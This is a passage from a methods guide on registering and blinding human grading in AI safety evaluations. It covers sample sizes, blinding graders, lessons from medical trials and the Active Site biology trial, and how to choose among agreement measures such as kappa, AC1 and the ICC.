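If the graders will not read every output, the plan should state the sample size and how the researchers will draw the sample, for instance 200 outputs from each arm, chosen with a random seed that the team publishes beforehand. If the researchers instead pick "interesting" outputs, or only those the judge flagged, they cannot estimate the overall rate from the sample without further assumptions.

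The sample size determines how small a rise in harmful outputs the trial can detect. If people grade 1,000 outputs in each arm, the trial has a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 20% harmful to about 27%. With 200 in each arm, the rate would have to rise to about 36% for the same chance of detection. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, against 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without any correction. But even with 1,000 human labels, the risk of any kind of wrong conclusion was still about 20%. With small human samples, false alarms are less of a problem than misses, but misses matter more in a test of dangerous capabilities.

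The plan must also fix how many people grade each output and how to combine their grades. Suppose 20% of the outputs are harmful, and each of three graders flags 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, making mistakes independently. If one flag is enough, the panel reports that 31% are harmful. A majority vote gives 20%, and a unanimous vote gives 15%. In the invented trial, both arms would move together, so the gap would stay at zero. But if the developer had promised not to release a model with a reported harmful share above 25%, the one-flag rule would block the release and the other two would allow it.

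McCaslin and colleagues point out that a majority vote can suppress legitimate dissent, while leaving the decision to one senior person gives that person too much influence. In their sample passage, three graders disagree on 23% of the questions and discuss each for 15 minutes. They drop the question if they cannot agree, which happens for 7% of responses. Dropping outputs this way would be risky in the invented trial, where 7% is 70 outputs per arm, twice the number that separates a null result from a significant one. The outputs that graders can't agree on are also likely to be borderline. A safer rule is to keep them, count them as harmful in the main analysis, and report the result with and without them.

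Calling in the third grader only when the first two disagree saves time. If they disagree on one output in five, the total falls from 800 hours to about 590. But nobody then catches the cases where the first two make the same mistake.

### Missing grades, the deadline and deviations

Graders sometimes fall ill, quit, or refuse to keep reading descriptions of weapons, so the plan should name substitutes and include a rule for outputs left ungraded. The shuffled reading order also helps, because if grading stops early, the graded outputs are still a random sample. They wouldn't be if the graders had read all of A first.

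The plan should set a deadline for grading. Without one, researchers can let an unwelcome grading exercise continue for months, or stop when the running total suits them. The plan should also state the conditions for an extension and who can grant it, and that person should not see the running total.

Carro and colleagues and Vaccaro all accept departures from a registered plan if researchers disclose and justify them. A useful log gives the date and reason for each change, whether anyone making it had seen the scores, and the result under the original rule. Replacing a sick grader before unblinding hardly matters. If the team moves the cut-off after unblinding, it should report the result under the original cut-off as the main finding and the new result as exploratory.

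### What STREAM adds

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for reports on completed evaluations, but its criteria make a good checklist for the plan. Each criterion is worth half a point if the evaluation meets the minimum and a full point if it gives more detail.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | How the authors developed it, with their qualifications and affiliation | Any checks on its quality |
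| Human graders | Qualifications and affiliation | Number and recruitment |
| Human grading process | Content of the instructions; blinded or not | Graders per item; method for settling disagreements |
| Human agreement | High or not | A suitable statistic, or the reason for not giving one |
| Model grader | Base model | Any modifications |
| Model grading process | Rubric, instructions and basis for judging | Example prompt; number of runs and method for combining them |
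| Model grader's validation | Against people, against another model, or none | An agreement statistic and the share of outputs checked, or the reason for not validating |

Researchers can try to fill in the table before the trial starts, and any cell they can't fill marks a decision they have not made.

STREAM covers how evaluations are reported, so McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can comply even if its evaluations are highly flawed, as long as outsiders have enough information to notice. An evaluator who writes that the graders were not blinded has met that part of the minimum. One who never validated the model grader can still earn full credit by briefly explaining why. The grading criteria don't require evaluators to report when they wrote the rubric, which is the first thing a reader of a registered trial needs to know. STREAM covers timing in its criteria on interpreting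 results.

### Two registered studies

Large AI studies can register their hypotheses and blind their scoring. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, March 2026) did both, with 62,808 observations of six frontier models. It tested whether a model's measured safety depends on its *scaffold*, the software that organizes how the model works through a task. Two scaffolds gave results within one percentage point of direct access to the model, and an equivalence test supported the claim that they made no practical difference. A third, called map-reduce, which splits a task into parts for separate model calls and merges the answers, lowered the safety rate by 7.3 percentage points, or roughly one extra unsafe result in every 14.

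Gringras attributes between 40% and 89% of that drop to the scaffold disrupting the evaluation's format, and the rest to the models behaving less safely. By his figures, the real loss of safety is between 0.8 and 4.4 points. Registration kept him from choosing his hypotheses after seeing the results, but he still had to work out how much of the score reflected safety. He also found that the models' safety rankings reversed completely from one benchmark to another, so a researcher free to choose the benchmark after seeing the results could have put a different model at the top.

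Gringras discloses in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) that language-model tools helped substantially with the scoring software and the statistics, while he set the hypotheses and the analysis plan himself. One of the models that helped build the software overlapped with the models under test, and he analyses that overlap separately. Other evaluators should make similar disclosures, since a model that helps write the scoring code for its own trial is not an independent grader.

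*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) is a registered audit of 18,574 papers that test language models. It measures how far the tested models lagged behind the best ones available at the time on Epoch AI's index of model capability. The median gap was 10.45 points across 12,668 papers, but 3.52 points across the 746 papers that stated when the testing took place and used a model with a score on the index. Both figures show a lag, but one is about three times the other, so the choice of which papers to count matters here in the same way that the handling of refusals does in other studies. The paper reports both figures, and also reports that one of its three registered confirmatory hypotheses did not reach significance, a kind of result that researchers often leave out.

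They write that they registered the study before posting the paper online, but it matters more whether they registered it before first seeing results. A plan filed after the analysis but before publication has a genuine time stamp, yet it could not have constrained the analysis. Anyone relying on a registered study should compare the time stamp with the date of the first output, or of the first score if the outputs already existed.

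### Objections to registering

Vaccaro argues convincingly that registration matters even when experiments are cheap, because low cost is what lets researchers search through versions until one works. She is replying to the economist John Horton and colleagues, who write that when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it. Their objection has even less force when the plan includes hundreds of hours of expert reading, since a mistake in the plan can waste much of that time and is much better found beforehand.

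A related complaint is that registration slows teams down. It does move work to the start, as Carro and colleagues concede, and they advise against using their protocol for very short timelines, purely exploratory work or routine tests with settled methods. They also say the UK AI Security Institute describes pre-registration as a way to speed up its evaluations while keeping their quality, though this isn't strong evidence because the institute is describing its own practice. Still, a team that tests a new model every few weeks can reuse one grading plan and change only the model's name, which takes minutes. Registration mainly burdens teams whose rubric is still changing. They should call their work exploratory until the rubric settles, and registration doesn't stop them from reporting a surprising result as a surprise.

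Cheating is harder to prevent. A team could run the whole trial in secret, keep the version that worked, and register that one. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried in the pilot, and to attest that data collection has not begun, though she admits that researchers can lie. Carro and colleagues suggest that reviewers could ask for changes to the plan, which would invalidate any result the team had already obtained. In a safety evaluation, a stronger safeguard is for an outside body to hold the final rubric in escrow and generate the outputs itself.

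Rerunning a team's published code would confirm the final numbers, but not reveal the 15 prompts that the team tried first. Some machine-learning researchers nonetheless think that publishing the code is enough. Others correctly object that any single registered version is arbitrary, because the result might change with another model or prompt. The remedy is to register several versions, with a rule for combining them, and report them all.

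Registering a measure does not make it valid. This objection should worry a safety evaluator most, but it is not among the six that Vaccaro answers. If the rubric in the invented trial overlooks a type of harm, the experts will overlook it in all 2,000 outputs, even if they follow the plan exactly. METR applied its standing rule on cheating correctly and still did not trust the answer. Registration may even make a poor measure look more respectable. Carro and colleagues raise a similar concern that fact sheets evaluators fill in afterwards can give a false sense of quality.

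Pre-registering a measure does not make it valid, but that is a reason to register more. Specialists can criticize the rubric before the trial, and the plan can include a test that the measure might fail. For example, the team could mix in 50 outputs that outside specialists have already classified, and commit to reporting the primary endpoint as unusable if the graders get more than five of them wrong. If the team decides what counts as failure only after seeing the graders' mistakes, it will be tempted to find that they did well enough.

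## How are graders kept blind, and does it matter?

A registered rubric fixes what graders look for, but they may still look harder at one arm than the other. In the invented trial, an expert who has heard that B is the riskier version might excuse vague instructions from A but condemn similar ones from B. Statisticians call this *differential error*, error whose rate differs between the arms. Having the expert read more outputs doesn't reduce it, because the bias stays in the same direction. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that researchers have no reliable way to correct for such bias afterwards, so they have to prevent it.

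### What to hide

A grading plan should keep five things from the graders:

- the arm, because graders tend to find the difference they expect, such as better plans from people who had an AI assistant
- the model's name, because a developer's reputation can sway a grader who knows nothing else about the trial
- the machine score, because graders may drift towards it, and their grades can then no longer check the machine (this is harder to hide once the developer has published it)
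- the other graders' marks, because a junior grader may defer to a senior one
- the order in which the models produced the outputs, because graders tire and change their standards, and if they read all of A first, that change will look like a difference between the arms

Hiding the AI judge's scores from human graders matters most when the team also wants to check the judge. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people scored a sample of participants' work using the judge's rubrics. They did not know which model had helped with the work, which experimental condition the participant was in, or what the judge had decided. On average, the judge scored work done with GPT models 0.33 points higher than the people did, and work done with Claude models 0.16 points higher. The judge therefore put the GPT work 0.29 points ahead of the Claude work, compared with 0.12 points for the people.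 If the graders had seen the judge's scores, they might have moved towards them, which would have shrunk the discrepancy.

Other numbers on the grading form can cause the same problem. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) used language models to judge how other models interpreted short animations. An audit found that the judges' prompt included a human comparison group's average score for each clip. This raised the judges' scores and made the comparison with that group partly circular. The judges did need each animation's script to know what the clip was meant to show. Similarly, graders in the invented trial need to see the user's request but not the name of the model that answered it.

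*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a Latin square to order the answers, which spreads the effect of fatigue evenly by putting every model in each position equally often. The researchers also removed the models' names from the answers before rating began. But each participant had personally put all 62 questions to all 10 models and may have remembered where some of the 620 answers came from, so the people who collect the outputs should not grade them.

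### The Active Site trial

Blinding is harder to organize when the arms are groups of people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Active Site laboratory trial, which tested whether language models help novices with the kind of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. One arm of 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, while the other 76 people had the internet with language models blocked. The primary endpoint was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

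The team registered the trial before participants started and the detailed statistical plan later, but before unblinding. An independent statistician assigned participants to the arms with random numbers from a public source, using times the team had registered, so outsiders could check that nobody had steered the assignment. The statistician then loaded the assignments into a database that hid them from staff.

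The participants knew whether they had a chatbot. The two arms worked in separate spaces, so anyone who saw a person hand over a sample could have worked out the arm. To hide whose sample was whose, the team gave each participant a secret code for submitting samples and a separate nickname, such as "Wise Wolf", for everyday use. Two couriers, who took no part in the design, assessment or analysis, collected the samples. The assessors received samples from both arms mixed together in batches, so that the time of arrival did not reveal the arm.

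A blinded committee of three decided which participants had attended enough sessions to count in a supporting analysis of people who followed the protocol. Its decisions affected the result for cell culture. Among all 153 participants, 68.8% of the language-model arm succeeded at it, against 55.3% of the internet arm, which is not quite significant (p = 0.059). Among the 128 whom the committee kept, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). If the committee had known which arm each participant was in, it might have biased the second comparison by how it treated a few doubtful absences.

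After the last session but before unblinding, the team cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original. It could give participants only small volumes of DNA, so it based the new threshold on what its own staff could achieve. It also replaced its registered significance test with one suited to very small counts. Such changes are acceptable before unblinding because the people making them don't know which arm will benefit, though readers have to trust that the two couriers, who did know, kept quiet.

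Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The team had planned for 40.4% and 18.8%, respectively. With so few successes, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' completion rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so language models could have helped a lot, hurt a lot or made no difference. Blinding protected the comparison from bias but could not make the estimate more precise.

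The trial measured its main outcomes mostly with a cell counter, a spectrophotometer, DNA sequencing and a test that counts copies of a viral genome. The staff's own checks, such as whether a sequence matched its target, required little judgment. The trial is therefore good evidence that a large AI safety study can keep its assessors blind, but not that a study can do so when assessors read free text.

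*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) is closer to the invented trial because people graded essays. The researchers recruited graders with master's degrees or doctorates through an online platform and did not tell them which condition each writer had been in. Three or four people graded each essay independently. The researchers told graders they would have a better chance of a $10 bonus if their scores were close to the others'. Hiding the other scores prevents copying, but a bonus like this still rewards graders for guessing what scores the others will give.

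### What blinding cannot hide

Free-text answers can contain clues to their source. Models differ in how long their answers are, how they use headings and lists, and how they word a refusal or a warning. In OpenAI's 2024 biology study, for example, a grader could have guessed which answers were written with GPT-4 because they were longer.

Readers' ability to recognize machine writing varies with the readers and the text. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes studies in which professional coaches often could not tell an AI's marathon training plan from an expert's, and spine surgeons could not tell AI-written personal statements from human ones. University lecturers in another study recognized 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, slightly better than chance. The four experts in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026)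 did much better with research proposals, recognizing 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the human ones. Two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, classified all 32 proposals correctly. An LLM judge may therefore recognize the source of a text even if the prompt does not name it.

Feedback can also make readers better at detecting AI-generated text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who received feedback on their guesses were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who did not. An expert who reads 2,000 outputs gets plenty of practice, so the team should give graders no feedback about sources, even during training.

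These studies asked people to separate AI writing from human writing. Two versions of one model probably resemble each other more closely, but an expert grading hundreds of outputs may still notice two recurring styles. She might not know which style is B's, but a few alarming answers in one style could make her stricter with other answers in that style.

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, went further and hid from the three examiners that some candidates were machines. Forty-two people preparing for the Thai bar exam wrote answers to three essay questions by hand, and eight language models answered the same questions. The team prompted the models to write flowing legal prose in the style of a handwritten student answer. They then copied the machine answers into the same kind of booklet, replaced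 all names with numbers and shuffled the booklets. Each examiner marked one question for all 50 candidates, so any examiner's strictness applied to every candidate.

The models averaged 13.12 points out of 30 and the people 12.04, but the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so the marks show no clear gap. The blinding was stronger than withholding names alone, because an examiner who doesn't suspect that some of the work came from models has no reason to look for it.

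A safety team can copy only part of this method. Asking for student-like prose changed what the models wrote, which is a problem in a harm trial because graders should read what a user would receive. Turning a numbered list into flowing prose could make dangerous instructions harder to follow and so less harmful. The team can safely remove names, file data and sentences in which a model identifies itself, and it can show every output in the same font. It should register the list of removals and have someone other than the graders carry them out. Even if graders know they are reading AI outputs, they don't need to know how many models there are or that one is newer.

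### Asking graders to guess

A team can measure how well its blinding worked by asking graders, after they finish grading, to guess which arm produced each output in a random subset. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* summarizes the guesses as the share of arm A's outputs that graders assign to A, minus the share of arm B's outputs that they assign to A. An index of 0 means the guesses contain no information about the arm, and 1 means they are always right.

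Suppose the experts in the invented trial guess the source of 100 outputs from each arm. They answer "A" for 60 of A's outputs and for 45 of B's. The index is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.28, so the experts can tell the versions apart, but only slightly. The lecturers who recognized 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones mistook the other 36% of human texts for AI, so they score 0.57 − 0.36 = 0.21. The reviewers of physics proposals score 0.79 − 0.28 = 0.51.

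The subtraction is necessary because people often favour one answer. *Effect of percutaneous electrical stimulation with high-frequency alternating currents at 30 kHz* compared an electrical treatment with a sham and used Bang's index, which runs from −1 to 1 and has a separate value for each arm. Another trial report, *Probiotic supplementation for anxiety symptoms in people with Parkinson’s disease*, counts values between −0.2 and 0.2 as successful blinding. Participants in the electrical trial scored 0.46 in the treated arm, which looks like a failure. But they scored −0.44 in the sham arm, because people in both arms tended to believe that they had the real treatment. The two values average 0.01, so the participants knew almost nothing. The assessor scored 0.48 and 0.46, which is a real failure. (The report of the electrical trial reads these values as percentages of correct guesses,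 but if nobody answers "don't know", a value of 0.48 means that 74% of the guesses were right.)

The simple index can also be used to estimate roughly how much prejudice could bias the result. Suppose 200 outputs in each arm are borderline, and an expert who believes that a borderline output came from B is 20 percentage points more likely to call it harmful. The false gap between the arms is the index × 200 × 0.20. With an index of 0.15, the gap is 6 outputs, or 0.6 percentage points. With 0.51, it is about 20 outputs. If the experts always recognized the source, the gap would be 40 outputs. They would label 200 outputs harmful in A and 240 in B, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.03) even though the models are equally harmful.

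A high index doesn't always mean that blinding failed. If B is more harmful, expert graders who expect this will guess "B" whenever they see harm and will often be right. The team can check for this by recalculating the index for only the outputs that the graders called harmless.

Graders should not be asked to guess a text's source while they are still grading, because the question makes them think about it. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), five admissions officers rated up to 100 essays each, both for quality and for how likely they were to be AI-written. Most could tell AI-written essays from human-written ones, though imperfectly. Asking both questions together suits a study of detection, but in a blinded trial it would draw attention to what graders should ignore.

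A team can measure this bias directly by changing the labels. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared evaluations of literary texts under true author labels, no labels and reversed labels. Before the invented trial starts, the team could show different experts the same 50 practice texts, some under A's name and some under B's. If experts call a text harmful more often when it bears B's name, the difference is an estimate of their bias.

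### What medicine has found

Medical researchers have studied blinded assessors for decades, with mixed results. They usually measure the effect of blinding with odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome, such as a relapse, between the treated and untreated groups. They divide the odds ratio from trials with unblinded assessors by the one from trials with blinded assessors. This ratio of odds ratios is 1 if blinding made no difference, and below 1 if the treatment looked better when assessors knew who had received it.

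*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 24 studies of how trial design affects results. Four covered all kinds of outcomes together, and their pooled ratio comparing unblinded with blinded assessors was 1.01. The ratio was 0.64 for subjective yes/no outcomes, but that figure came from one study. For outcomes on a scale, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by about a quarter of a standard deviation. For the time until an event, the ratio was 0.73.

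The difference between 1.01 and 0.64 is easy to explain if the first figure mixes outcomes that depend on opinion with outcomes that don't. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* gives death from any cause as an outcome that unblinded assessors are unlikely to bias. The study behind 0.64 also has a strong design because it compared blinded and unblinded assessments of the same outcome within the same trials, whereas separate trials can differ in many ways besides blinding.

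Later work weakened the case. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled 12 studies covering 1,579 trials, found a ratio of 0.82, and rated the evidence as low certainty. Nearly all the studies had a high or probably high risk of bias, mainly because trials that skip blinding tend to have other weaknesses too. The one study that adjusted for such weaknesses found a ratio of 1.04 (very low certainty). Three studies that compared assessors within the same trials gave 0.86 (moderate certainty).

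The table applies these ratios to the invented trial. Suppose the experts know which arm each output comes from and expect B, the newer version, to be safer. Blind graders would find 200 harmful outputs in each arm. The last column shows how many the experts would report for B if their count for A stayed at 200.

| Evidence on unblinded assessors | Ratio (95% interval) | Harmful outputs reported in B |
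|---|---|---|
| Page and colleagues, all outcomes | 1.01 (0.90–1.13) | 202 (184–220) |
| Page and colleagues, subjective yes/no outcomes | 0.64 (0.43–0.96) | 138 (97–194) |
| Pitre and colleagues, yes/no outcomes | 0.82 (0.71–0.96) | 170 (151–194) |
| Pitre and colleagues, within the same trials | 0.86 (0.81–0.92) | 177 (168–187) |
| Pitre and colleagues, adjusted | 1.04 (0.88–1.22) | 206 (180–234) |

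A gap of about 35 outputs is significant in this trial. A value of 0.64 would therefore produce a false finding that B is safer, while 0.82 and 0.86 would produce most of that gap, so a small chance difference would be enough to make it significant.

Two other studies raise doubts about whether poor blinding is a special risk for subjective outcomes. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017) analysed 2,443 trials and found a ratio of 0.87 for inadequate or unclear blinding. But its measure combined the blinding of patients, staff and assessors, and the bias did not differ consistently between subjective outcomes and deaths. Results did vary more between trials when subjective outcomes lacked blinding, so the average may hide large errors in individual trials. *Influence of lack of blinding on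 the estimation of medication-related harms* looked at side effects instead of benefits. The ratio for unblinded assessors was 1.00 overall and 1.01 for subjective outcomes, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.11.

The estimates could also be too small. Pitre and colleagues note that many trials do not report who was blinded, so researchers presumably misclassify some of them, which would hide part of any real effect. The direction of the bias can also vary. In one group of trials reported by Page and colleagues, which compared a drug taken by mouth with the same drug given into a vein, the ratio was 1.33. The new form looked worse when assessors knew who had received it, although the interval (0.98 to 1.82) just includes 1, which would mean no effect. Biases in opposite directions can cancel out in an average while still distorting each trial.

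### Which case AI grading resembles

*Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) separates outcomes that an instrument measures without interpretation from outcomes that a person has to rate or interpret, such as whether a patient had a heart attack. Most of the Active Site outcomes belong to the first type. An expert's decision about whether a free-text answer is harmful belongs to the second, so the closest match in the medical evidence is the subjective yes/no outcome with a ratio of 0.64.

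That figure is probably too pessimistic for a well-run AI trial. It comes from one study with a wide interval, and Pitre and colleagues found a smaller effect when they pooled within-trial comparisons. Outside graders have not treated a patient in the trial and have no personal hopes for the result, and a detailed rubric leaves them less room for opinion. But many experts already have strong views about particular AI companies, and the developer's own staff sometimes do the grading. The 0.82 or 0.86 is a more reasonable guess than either extreme, and an effect of that size could still change the result of a trial in which the gap between the arms is small.

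The uncertainty is a poor reason to skip blinding, because hiding the source takes so little effort in an AI trial. A script can remove a model's name from 2,000 files in seconds, whereas a surgical patient's scar can reveal the treatment. In medical trials, blinding is also much more common when the assessor is an outsider. Kahan and colleagues examined 125 trials in which some of the people involved knew the treatment and someone had to assess the outcome. Overall, 26% reported blinded assessment, but the share was 71% where independent assessors did the work and 24% where doctors or carers did. Half did not report whether the assessment was blinded.

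Some AI trials cannot blind everyone, for instance when a supervisor has to watch an agent work in real time. Kahan and colleagues suggest that medical trials with this problem send photographs or recordings to an independent committee. An AI team could save the agent's full transcript, remove the model's name and have outside experts grade it later. The supervisor's impressions would not count toward the primary endpoint.

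## What does agreement between graders show?

Blinded graders who use the same rubric can still disagree. In the invented trial, one expert might call an answer harmful because its instructions would work, while another passes it because they are in any textbook. *Inter-rater agreement* measures how often graders working separately give the same grade. Analysts can calculate it without knowing which arm each answer came from, so they can check whether the experts are applying the same standard while the trial is still blind.

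The measured agreement between two graders depends heavily on the formula. For the same 100 outputs, it can be 0.92 on one common measure and 0.29 on another.

### Five measures of agreement

Suppose that, before the trial starts, two experts practise on 100 outputs from an older model that rarely produces anything harmful. They agree that 2 outputs are harmful and 90 are harmless. They disagree on the other 8, and each expert calls 4 of those harmful.

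*Raw agreement* is the share of outputs with matching grades, here 0.92. It is easy to understand, but part of it is due to chance. Each expert flagged 6 of the 100 outputs. If they had picked their 6 at random, they would still have agreed on about 89 outputs, because most would have been flagged by neither expert.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

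Chance agreement is the probability that both graders flag an output plus the probability that both pass it, or 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887) = 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

*Gwet's AC1* uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance agreement. For a yes/no grade, the estimate is twice the average share flagged times the average share passed, or 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113. AC1 is then (0.92 − 0.113) ÷ (1 − 0.113) = 0.91. Unlike kappa's estimate, this one can't exceed one half. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* explains that the statistician Kilem Gwet considers it implausible that luck could account for more than half of the agreement.

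*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the example it is 0.294, almost the same as kappa. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, calls the two equivalent for a pair of graders and unordered categories, which is approximately true. Alpha is more flexible because it works with any number of graders, with missing grades, and with ordered scales, where grades of 1 and 5 disagree more than grades of 4 and 5.

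The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is for numerical scores, such as points on a long rubric. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between outputs rather than from differences between graders or random error. It has several forms, which can give different results. Suppose one grader scores four outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The form that measures consistency ignores the constant one-point difference and gives 1.00, while the form that measures absolute agreement counts it and gives 0.77. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, since a gap between them is a sign of systematic bias.

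The ICC also depends on how varied the outputs are. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* notes that choosing participants with larger differences in age could raise the ICC of its brain scan measurements. Likewise, graders whose scores are typically half a point off will have a high ICC on a mixture of dangerous and harmless answers, but a low one if nearly all the answers are harmless.

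The choice of measure should follow the kind of grade:

- For a yes/no grade from two people, use kappa, with raw agreement beside it.
- For three or more graders, or when some grades are missing, use alpha.
- For ordered grades such as 1 to 5, use alpha or a weighted kappa, both of which allow partial credit for near misses.
- For point totals, use the ICC, in the single-grader form if one person's score will count and in the averaged form if the trial will use the panel's mean.
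- When one grade is rare, report AC1 as well as kappa, never instead of it.

### Why rare harms split the measures

The gap between 0.29 and 0.91 arises because harm is rare. When graders pass almost every output, they often agree by chance, which leaves little room for the agreement beyond chance that kappa measures. Here the graders could have exceeded chance agreement by at most 0.113, and they exceeded it by 0.033, which gives a kappa of 0.29. The table shows three pairs of graders, and each pair agrees on 92 outputs in 100.

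| What the graders did | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each flagged 6, with 2 in common | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| One flagged 8, the other flagged none | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Each flagged 50, with 46 in common | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The case in the middle row occurs in practice. Two people labelled reports of AI harms for *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), and kappa was 0.000 on subsets where one of them used only the more common label, while AC1 stayed high. The researchers attribute this to a flaw in kappa, and many statisticians would agree. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, describe the effect as a paradox and favour AC1. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses AC1 as its main measure for the same reason.

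Other researchers treat a low kappa as a sign of real disagreement. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models labelled the same answers. In one category they marked nearly all of them "false", so raw agreement was high. Kappa was low, however, and the researchers concluded that the models did not agree on which answers deserved the rare label.

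Both sides have a point. Suppose two graders each flag 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones, and make mistakes independently. If 20% of the outputs are harmful, as in the invented trial, their kappa is 0.67. If only 2% are harmful, it drops to 0.23, although the graders are just as good. Kappa is therefore a poor way to compare the skill of panels that graded different material. But at 2%, only about 27% of the outputs each grader flags are truly harmful, so a low kappa fairly reflects how little a single flag can be trusted. AC1 rises from 0.83 to 0.89, which would reassure a reader even though most flags are now false alarms.

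The warning matters more for a safety evaluation, because the rare label is the one that could stop a release. A second grader who marked everything harmless without reading it would produce the middle row of the table, and AC1 would not reveal the problem. The best remedy is to publish the counts. In the worked example, ten outputs were marked harmful by at least one expert, and the experts agreed on two of them. Few readers would call that good agreement about harm, whichever formula they prefer. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also recommends separate measures for each class, because no single number describes the quality of the labels.

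### Naming the measure and the pass mark

A team that chooses its measure after grading could report the worked example as a success or a failure. The labels researchers attach to the numbers make this easier. On the scale by Landis and Koch, a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 is "fair" and one above 0.80 is "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch admitted that their bands were arbitrary. Researchers still use the bands widely, sometimes for AC1, which *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns is inappropriate. AC1 usually comes out higher than kappa, and nobody has yet set thresholds for it, as *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition* notes.

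The choice of statistic can make a large difference on real data. In the comparison of kappa and AC1 on personality disorders, one pair of raters scored 0.565 on kappa and 0.757 on AC1, so the same ratings would count as "moderate" on kappa and "substantial" on AC1. The label also depends on which thresholds are used. An ICC of 0.45 is "fair" on a scale common in psychology and "poor" on the one used in the brain-scan study.

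The grading plan should therefore name the measure, the pass mark, and what happens if the panel misses it. It should also state that the analysts will use grades given before any discussion, because graders will naturally agree after talking through their differences. The pass mark should take account of uncertainty. In the worked example, the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.29 runs from about −0.07 to 0.65, so it is hard to tell a bad panel from a decent one using 100 outputs with few harmful ones. With harm at 20% and a kappa of 0.67, the interval from 100 outputs is about 0.50 to 0.85. A team that wants to show that agreement is above 0.6 will need several hundred practice outputs, or a practice set with more harmful ones. If it raises the share of harmful outputs, it should say so, because the kappa from that set will be higher than the one from the trial.

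### Two panels of clinicians

The results of expert grading can differ widely, as two mental-health studies from 2026 show. Both asked licensed clinicians to judge whether chatbots respond safely to people in distress.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses by four language models, without knowing which model had written each one. The psychiatrists scored eight factors, including severity of harm, empathy, and how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, which is poor. Disagreement was highest on responses to people with hallucinations, slightly above suicide and self-harm, which the researchers present as the worst cases. Ratings differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.60 points on suicide, 0.57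 on self-harm, and 0.46 on attention-deficit disorder, where disagreement was lowest. The gap of 0.14 points between suicide and attention-deficit disorder is statistically significant but modest on a five-point scale.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested VERA-MH, an automated safety evaluation, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk, with three clinicians rating each conversation, and they didn't know which chatbot they were reading. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.77. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, then graded the same conversations with the same form, and alpha for the clinicians and the judge together was 0.76.

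| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | Three psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks | Six psychologists and counsellors from one company |
| Material | Single replies on many mental-health problems | Conversations of up to 20 turns on suicide risk |
| Scale | Eight factors, each scored 1 to 5 | Five dimensions, four categories, decided by 30 specific items |
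| Training | One 90-minute session | Training and calibration, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
| Alpha over all ratings (95% interval) | 0.15 (0.13–0.17) | 0.77 (0.71–0.82) |

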